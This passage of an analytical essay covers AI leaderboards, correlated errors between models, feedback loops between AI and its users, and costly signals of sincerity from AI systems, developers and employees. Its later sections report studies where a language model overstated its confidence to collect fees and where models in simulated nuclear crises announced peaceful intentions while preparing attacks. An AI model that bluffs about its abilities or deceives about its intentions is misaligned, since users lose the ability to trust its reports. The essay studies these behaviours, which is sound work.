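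The number of users goes out of date more slowly, because it includes people who made their choice long ago. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 56 percent of ChatGPT users had been using it for more than 18 months. By comparison, Arena added models to its leaderboards on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026. As in the theoretical models of changing environments, a majority formed under old conditions can delay the spread of something better. The harm is usually smaller here than with a diseased crop, since an old AI model doesn't get worse when a better one appears.

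Changes to the tests make progress harder to follow. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50, even though the models had not got worse. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of AI models, warns that scores from two versions may differ because of the tests as well as the models.

### A general rank and a particular task

Anyone who combines several tests into one score has to decide how much each should count. In the June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's index, a test of professional work counted for 20 percent and avoiding made-up answers (hallucinations) for 4 percent. At that weight, a model that cut its hallucination rate from 50 percent to zero would gain about 2 points out of 100. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 topped the index that summer with a hallucination rate of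 50 percent. It could have been an excellent choice for writing software that a programmer would test, but a risky one for looking up drug doses.

Similarly, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that February's leader came first in only six of ten categories. Users also seem to notice that assistants' strengths vary by task. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33 percent of coding tasks, although only 7 percent of people used it as their main assistant overall. Awan and colleagues' respondents rated Claude above Gemini for technical work (4.00 to 3.19) but below it for creating content (3.14 to 3.48).

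A vote-based ranking can hide such differences because common questions outweigh rare ones. Arena classes 5.5 percent of its questions as expert-level. A model that won 70 percent of votes on those and 49 percent on the rest would win about 50 percent overall, and would look average to a specialist who checked only the general ranking. Arena has published a separate expert ranking since November 2025, along with eight for occupational fields such as law and medicine. These rankings are more relevant to a specialist, but each has fewer votes, so its scores are less certain.

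People can also spend an afternoon testing assistants on their own work, which can reveal large differences that a general ranking may not show. Suppose a user compares two assistants on 21 typical tasks without knowing which answer came from which. If one assistant gives the better answer on 70 percent of the user's tasks overall, it will win a majority of the 21 about 97 percent of the time. If it is better on only 52 percent, it will win a majority about 57 percent of the time, so the test will often pick the wrong assistant, but the mistake will hardly matter.

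However, the user has to be able to recognize the better answer. A programmer can test code by running it, but a patient comparing two explanations of a symptom may only know which is more convincing.

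## When AI systems agree with each other and learn from their users

A patient who can't judge between two explanations of a symptom could ask several AI systems and go with the majority. This often works with people who judge independently, because the majority is usually right more often than one person alone. But AI systems from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make many of the same mistakes.

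### Comparing errors

Agreement alone shows little about whether models' errors are related. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on about 81 percent of questions even if their errors are independent. Researchers therefore focus on the questions that models get wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They compared 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on another. Each Helm question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60 percent of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had more options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

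More accurate models shared more of their errors. Kim and colleagues' estimates on Helm imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies match about 60 percent of the time. The rate rises to about 74 percent if each model is one standard deviation more accurate, while coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. Someone who consults the best model from each of several companies therefore gets less variety than they might expect.

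The questions may explain part of this. Accurate models miss few easy questions, and the ones they miss may have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for mistakes in the answer key of a test where 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 when outliers counted for less. About 5.5 percent of the answers in the key looked doubtful, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 percent.

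Correlation is the other common measure. It is 0 when two models fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions. If each is wrong a fraction *e* of the time and their errors have a correlation of *r*, they are both wrong with probability

*e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

Two models that are each wrong on 10 percent of questions would both be wrong on 1 percent if their errors were independent, but on about 6 percent if the correlation between their errors (*r*) were 0.56.

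### What ten judges are worth

Averaging the judgments of *n* independent judges divides the variance of their errors by *n*. When every pair of judges has an error correlation of *r*, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be with independence. The group is then only as informative as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to ten AI judges that had to pick the better of two answers. The judges were five small models, each with two different sets of instructions. On 1,133 pairs of answers, their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth

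10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5

independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, since the number can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 4.8.

Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time, hardly more often than one of them alone. The small models shared few errors with the leading ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones took the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, because the small models were right just two thirds of the time.

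The effective number measures how precise an average is, not how often a majority is right. Suppose questions come in four equally common types, and three models are each wrong on half of all questions. If all three fail on one type and a different single model fails on each of the others, the majority is wrong a quarter of the time. If no model fails on one type and a different pair fails on each of the others, the majority is wrong three quarters of the time. In both cases, the errors of any two models are uncorrelated.

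This matters in practice because models can all fail together more often than comparisons of pairs suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.3 percent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. On the problems that every model failed, no method of choosing among their answers could have found a correct one. The 5.2 percent figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

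### Forecasts and legal questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 forecasting questions. Each error was the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro gives about 1.3.

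The correlation probably overstates how many mistaken beliefs the models shared. If two perfect weather forecasters both say there is a 30 percent chance of rain, their errors will be identical whether it rains or not. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but this range comes from separate research, which may have used more predictable events. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

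A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority's answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5 percent. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

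The 15 models averaged about 75 percent accuracy, and the worst scored only 57.7 percent. A majority of 15 independent voters, each about 75 percent accurate, would be right about 98 percent of the time, so weak models were not the main problem. However, some of the shared failures came from unfair questions, including a few that depended on documents the models had not seen.

The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models. It would have been a good choice for a lawyer who did not know which model was best, but not for one who had seen a reliable test.

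### How people respond to a panel

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an online experiment on how 348 people used advice from several AI systems. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. For each prediction, they gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and each was right in exactly 70 percent of cases. GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

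Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks, raising average accuracy on income from 70.6 to 73.7 percent and median accuracy on dating from 64 to 68 percent. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that three-to-two splits confused people. The extra advisers may also have added little information, since all of them were decision trees trained on the same 500 examples.

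Unanimous panels had a strong influence. In the income task, participants whose correct first answer conflicted with the panel's majority kept their answer 60 percent of the time when the three advisers were split, but only 21 percent when all three agreed. In panels of five, one dissenter weakened this influence in two tasks. In the reoffending task, for instance, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67 percent of the time when all five advisers agreed and 38 percent when one dissented.

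Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, although Tsuchiya and Baba call the response to unanimity overreliance. When participants had disagreed with the panel, they gave up more correct answers if the advisers were unanimous, but they also corrected more wrong ones, so they were no less accurate overall. Dissent made people more cautious without always making them more accurate. In the reoffending task, participants who had disagreed with a panel of five ended up right 67 percent of the time when it was unanimous and 37 percent when it had one dissenter.

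Agreement among AI agents may influence people more on questions of fact. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), agreement among a majority of agents changed people's opinions more on factual claims than on preferences.

### Learning from a system that learns from its users

The discussion so far has treated AI systems' knowledge as fixed. But people increasingly learn from AI systems, and later systems learn from what those people write. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added such a system to Rogers' model. In each round, their 1,000 simulated people either learn alone, which takes effort and often fails, or copy a person or the AI without effort. The AI then updates to match the population. If 60 percent of people have the right behavior, anyone who copies the AI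 in the next round has a 60 percent chance of getting it.

The AI spread but did not leave the population better informed. In the long run, about 58 percent of people had the right behavior, the same as when everyone learned alone. As in Rogers' original model, the more people copied, the fewer new discoveries there were to copy. That percentage stayed the same when the AI was made easier to use relative to human teachers. It also stayed the same when access to the AI was blocked whenever people could expect to do better alone, although they then used it much less.

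The population did benefit when people acted as critical learners, checking the AI's answer and learning for themselves if it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *a* and learning alone succeeds with probability *b*, a person who does this ends up right with probability

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With *a* at 58 percent and *b* at 63 percent, that is about 84 percent. The AI then learns from a better-informed population, so its answers improve too, provided people can recognize a wrong answer.

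Collins and colleagues also let the AI learn from the world directly, as a coding system does when it runs a program. This helped the population a lot if the AI usually learned correctly. If the AI often drew the wrong conclusions, the population did worse unless people checked its answers. In another version, each use of the AI reduced a person's own ability to learn by 10 percent, so someone who used it ten times kept about 35 percent of that ability. The population did worse than when people checked answers without losing skill, but it recovered if they could also learn from other people, even when that was more demanding.

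Having several AI systems doesn't solve the problem by itself. A follow-up paper, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), simulated three: one learned from people who had learned alone, one from people who had copied, and one from everyone. When people chose among their options at random, 57.8 percent acquired the right behavior. When a program tracked how well each source performed and told people which to use, 92.6 percent did. The program could do this because it had reliable information about who was right, which users of an opaque practice lack.

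Real people also chose helpers poorly without guidance. Bhatt and colleagues let participants hand mathematics questions to an AI or a human helper by giving up points. Without suggestions about which helper to use, participants got 58 percent right, compared with 60 percent in an earlier group that had no helpers. Suggestions raised this to about 61 percent. These differences are small, and the earlier group had only 20 people.

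AI models also learn from one another's output. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, separates two ways in which this loses knowledge: copies can leave things out, or they can faithfully preserve facts that are no longer true. Suppose new human writing gives each new model a fraction *φ* of the current facts, the model copies the rest perfectly from its predecessor, and a fraction *u* of facts change between models. The share of facts that the models get right settles at

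*φ* / (1 − (1 − *φ*)(1 − *u*))

If 5 percent of facts change each time, models that get 30 percent of the facts from new writing will be right about 90 percent of the time. If people write less and that share falls to 10 percent, they will be right only 69 percent of the time. In Le's experiments with 2,000 invented facts, faster change led to more outdated answers, at about the rate a fuller version of the formula predicts.

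Using different models may slow the loss, but someone still has to find out what has changed. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that models learning from AI output kept their quality longer when they were diverse than when one kind dominated.

It is less clear how far this loop has gone outside simulations. Spiro looked at 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and found no clear sign that human forecasts had moved toward the AI models' errors. The test would have missed a small effect, and these forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were much less accurate than they were.

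### When agreement is still evidence

Agreement among models is still evidence that an answer is right, although shared errors make that evidence weaker. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95 percent of the time. However, the models were unanimous on only about a third of the questions.

Agreement between AI systems is better evidence that an answer is right when the systems learned in different ways. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed tests in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. For 77 percent of the questions, at least four fifths of its answers were the same, but the most common answer was wrong for 48 percent of those questions. Changing the instructions may not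 help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that using different reasoning strategies across repeated attempts at mathematics problems did not bring the expected improvement.

Users can test for shared errors by asking the systems questions they already know the answers to. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of such questions to measure each AI judge's accuracy and find which mistakes the judges share. It also helps if each system checks a claim separately. Three systems that rely on the same web page provide only one source, however different the systems are.

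When users can verify answers, they don't need to count votes. Manrique and colleagues note that for 98.4 percent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right one about 98.7 percent of the time, so this result does not show that the models collectively knew the law. A lawyer would still have to look up the statute to find out which answer was right. A programmer who gets five programs from five systems can run them all and keep one that works, even if the other four share a bug. But the tests have to come from another source, since a system that misunderstood the task could write both a faulty program and a test that it passes.

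## Whether AI systems can give costly signals of sincerity

A user who can't check an answer may try to judge whether its source is sincere. The test is how much an insincere sender would lose by taking the same action, as with the man who eats the mushroom he has just called safe. With AI, the sender could be the system itself, the company that developed it, or someone who works there.

### What an AI system has to lose

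Someone who apologizes to a friend has to admit fault and find the right words. A language model can write a moving apology in seconds, whether or not it will make the same mistake in its next answer. It can produce fluent explanations and statements of certainty just as easily.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) argues that even good work from an AI system is a weak signal, because a defective program or report can look just like a sound one. An AI's answer is both the product and the evidence of its quality, so the user has to check it, which is hardest for people who know little about the subject.

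A signal from an AI system could be costly if the system risked losing reward, freedom from inspection or future use. Reward mainly affects a model during training, and if the people who rate answers prefer confident ones, training encourages confidence whether or not it is justified. Agreeing to inspection is also a weak signal, because the operator can usually monitor the system without its agreement. Future use is more promising, since users can stop relying on a system that misleads them.

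*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models whether this threat is enough. For example, a programmer can write a feature herself, which takes $60 worth of effort, or pay an AI agent $20 to try. A working feature is worth $100 to her. She gains $40 by writing it herself, so she should delegate only if the agent is more than 60 percent likely to succeed. The agent knows its chances and reports either high or low confidence. It collects the fee even if it fails, and she sees how well it does only if she delegates.

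An agent that cares only about fees will not report honestly. If the programmer believed that all its reports were honest, she would blame every failure on bad luck. The agent could then report high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without harming its reputation. In the two-round game that Arghal and colleagues analyzed, the threat of losing the next fee can make such an agent bluff less often, but doesn't make it honest. A programmer who trusts the agent more will also excuse more of its bluffs.

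Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its probability of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 percent of those it would probably complete. In a second test, it answered real mathematics questions and had to estimate its own chances of success. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and about 19 points in it. When it reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent in it.

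Users cannot solve this problem just by being skeptical. If half of all tasks are easy, only about 64 percent of confident reports from an agent that bluffs this often are about easy tasks. A user who knows this can trust every confident report less, but she can't tell which ones are bluffs. Arghal and colleagues calculated that the model's reporting would eliminate 68 percent of the benefit that a trusting user would get from an honest agent. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the model bluffed. However, the users in these calculations followed a formula, and an ordinary assistant may lack the reason to seek fees that the game gave the model.

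Models also sometimes announce one intention and act on another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model declared what it intended to do and separately chose an action. The models sometimes signaled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. This shows that a stated intention is weak evidence when a model has something to gain by misleading. But the rules allowed bluffing, which is normal in such games, so the result doesn't show that the models would deceive a user who asked for medical advice.

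### When an admission or a track record counts

There is also a case that AI systems can give costly signals. In the Confidence Game, an agent that reports low confidence usually gives up a fee. A dishonest agent has less reason to do this, so the report is evidence of honesty. If half of all tasks are easy, and a user starts out 50 percent sure that an agent is honest rather than one that bluffs as often as the tested model did, a report of low confidence should make her about 69 percent sure that it is honest.

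A dishonest agent could still give up a small fee to earn trust before a more valuable task. A long track record is harder to fake. If a deceptive system misleads its user in an average of one task per 1,000, and she always notices, it has about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without misleading her. If she initially thought the system was equally likely to be deceptive or honest, 1,000 tasks without deception should make her about 73 percent sure it is honest. After 5,000 such tasks, she should be more than 99 percent sure.

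This reasoning fails if the system behaves differently when more is at stake. One of Payne's models seemed passive in games with no deadline, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. A record of honest answers about recipes may likewise be weak evidence of how a system will behave when it controls a bank account. The record also has to come from the same system, and developers often replace models within months.

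An AI system's words in a single conversation are poor evidence of sincerity, because the system risks almost nothing by saying them. The evidence is better when someone records how the system performs on similar tasks and can stop using it, but only if the prospect of losing work affects how the system behaves.

Honesty is also different from ability. An agent that predicts it will fail and then fails gives evidence that it is honest but not very capable. Arghal and colleagues found that ability can make up for much dishonesty. If all agents were dishonest, a user who believed them would benefit from them only if at least 64 percent were highly able. Even if all were highly able, she would benefit 36 percent less than she would from honest agents.

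Sincerity doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In Payne's simulations, conflicts escalated faster when both sides had credible reputations.

### Checking claims instead of judging sincerity

A user who can check a claim doesn't need to know whether its source believes it. But checking takes time, and some claims can't be checked. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) studied this situation with a game called MixTalk, in which one AI model, the sender, tries to persuade another, the receiver. The sender might be describing a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver can check, and decides which to mention and whether to tell the truth. The receiver can make only a few checks before estimating all the facts. If a check exposes a lie, the sender is penalized.

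The penalty for lying has to be larger when checks are rarer. If a receiver checks three of 12 checkable facts at random, a sender that lies about one of them has a 25 percent chance of exposure. For the sender to lose by lying on average, the penalty has to be more than three times the gain from a successful lie. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain.

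Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules for one pair of models to test the effect of checking. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped inventing facts but omitted unfavorable ones more often. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under the second rule.

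In theory, omission should not help a sender for long. Hila describes the standard argument from economics that if buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, honest sellers will disclose everything they can. The models in MixTalk did not consistently assume the worst. In the larger version of the game, senders left out at least half of the information, weighted by its importance to them, and three of the five receivers assumed roughly average values for what was missing.

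Asking one AI system to check another may help, but a persuasive system is not necessarily a good judge. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the two best senders and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver and the second-worst sender. With only five models, this pattern could be coincidence, and GPT-4.1 mini was poor at both roles. Receivers can also learn to check more efficiently. When Mahmud and colleagues told one model how the most successful receivers had used their checks, its checking costs in the larger game fell by about 19 percent and it did better overall.

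Hila adds that people may check less than would be best for everyone, because someone who passes on an unchecked report saves time while others bear much of the harm from its errors. Employers can change this by requiring sources or audits. Hila's argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often people skip checks for this reason.

### What developers give up

A company can lose money, customers and lawsuits, so it can give costlier signals than its AI system can. The least costly is a pledge with no deadline, such as the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that governments and AI companies signed on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies.

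Under the declaration, developers promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have ways of shutting down models, including during training and internal use. But the text sets no dates or penalties, and Stanciuc reports that it contains no shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power. A company that planned to change nothing could have signed it. The promise to publish test results in a standard format could become more informative, because outsiders could see who kept it.

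Publishing information that helps competitors is a stronger signal. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". But an insincere company would give away just as much by publishing the same record, and a record of steady progress is also good publicity.

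A company's report on itself would be more convincing if the results were unfavorable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how well the company oversees its own AI agents. Such figures could embarrass a company with poor oversight, although Anthropic chose what to measure.

Delaying a model can cost a developer far more, but outsiders may not know the reason for the delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that they also described a September pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's top models, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They named no outside verifier.

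Suppose a sincere developer would pause for safety half the time and an insincere one 5 percent of the time. If outsiders start with even odds and verify a pause, they should be about 91 percent sure that the developer is sincere. But an insincere developer might also describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. If this raised its chance of announcing a pause to 30 percent, outsiders who can't verify the announcement should be only about 63 percent sure.

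The proposed limits may not constrain developers much, since developers could pass each one after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a fixed threshold could stop a developer that lacked the required safeguard, though the threshold would have to be hard to avoid.

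*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the December 4 reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss record and argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models by rewarding good results. The Rupture Brief gives an example from Kaplan's figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit while making its models much more capable. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't easily compare the results. Kaplan works for a competitor, but this objection doesn't depend on Kaplan's sincerity.

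Outside audits would make such promises harder to fake. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. An audit is a useful signal because a developer with something to hide risks more from it than one that has told the truth. The plan's value will depend on whether the evaluators can publish bad news without the company's permission.

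Accepting liability can be the most informative signal for ordinary errors. If a developer promises to pay $100 for every harmful error, and its system makes one such error per 1,000 answers, the promise costs an average of 10 cents an answer. If the system makes one per 20 answers, it costs $5. A developer that could charge 50 cents more per answer for the guarantee would profit only with the better system. The guarantee also compensates customers if the developer was sincere but wrong. It works less well when errors are hard to prove, or when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. In the Paris declaration, governments recognize the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, but the declaration does not commit companies to any such payments.

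### Staff who warn and staff who stay silent

Employees often know more than outsiders about a company's systems, and can lose their jobs for criticizing them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. The interviewees said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

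An employee who declines to vouch for a product acts against the employer's interests, and perhaps their own if they hold shares. This makes employees' warnings more credible than a company's praise for its own safety work. But anonymous sources risk less than named ones, and colleagues who talk to one another may not have reached their views independently. A warning that a model is too powerful to release can also work as advertising. Calls to stop training altogether are harder to explain this way, because stopping would threaten the company's business.

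Criticism made under the critic's own name is not always a costly signal either. Mills quotes a September post in which Anthropic's alignment lead warned that AI development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The post quoted an essay by the company's chief executive on the same subject, so the alignment lead probably risked little by writing it.

Silence is weak evidence of safety when speaking up is dangerous. Suppose an employee has a 30 percent chance of thinking a model is unsafe. If worried employees speak up only one time in ten, the employee's silence lowers that chance to about 28 percent. If they speak up eight times in ten, silence lowers it to about 8 percent. The Paris declaration commits governments to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. This protection makes warnings less risky to give, and so weaker evidence of sincerity, but it makes silence more informative.

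Staff also show what they think of a system by how they use it. An engineer who uses a model to write code shows that it is useful, unless the employer requires it. Letting the model run unsupervised on a system the engineer is responsible for would be better evidence of trust. A company that keeps a model for internal use shows that it values what the model can do, but not that it considers the model safe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

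Insiders who think the problem is fixable and those who don't may be equally sincere, so outsiders would learn more from the internal test results than from how strongly either group feels.

### Effort in messages between people

AI also weakens a signal that people give one another. A thoughtful letter used to show that its writer had spent time on it, but AI can now write one in seconds. To test how readers respond, Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and judge its sender. Some participants learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had generated it, and some that either was possible. The rest read it with no mention of AI.

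Participants judged the sender much more negatively when they knew that AI had generated the message. When nobody mentioned AI, they judged the sender about as favorably as when they knew that a person had written every word. Yet 46 percent of participants said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

Readers who allowed for the possibility that AI wrote a message would be less impressed by the sender. If they would rate the sender 6 out of 7 for a human-written message and 4 for a generated one, and they thought there was a one in four chance that AI had written it, they should rate the sender 5.5. Zhu and Molnar found that participants' impressions were too favorable even when the instructions pointed out that AI might have written the message. The emails were hypothetical, and people may be more suspicious when they have something to lose.

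These reactions discourage senders from admitting that they used AI, since admitting it makes a worse impression and those who hide it usually get credit for the effort. Senders who want to show that they took trouble may have to do something that AI can't do for them, such as writing an apology by hand, which takes time even if the words came from a chatbot.
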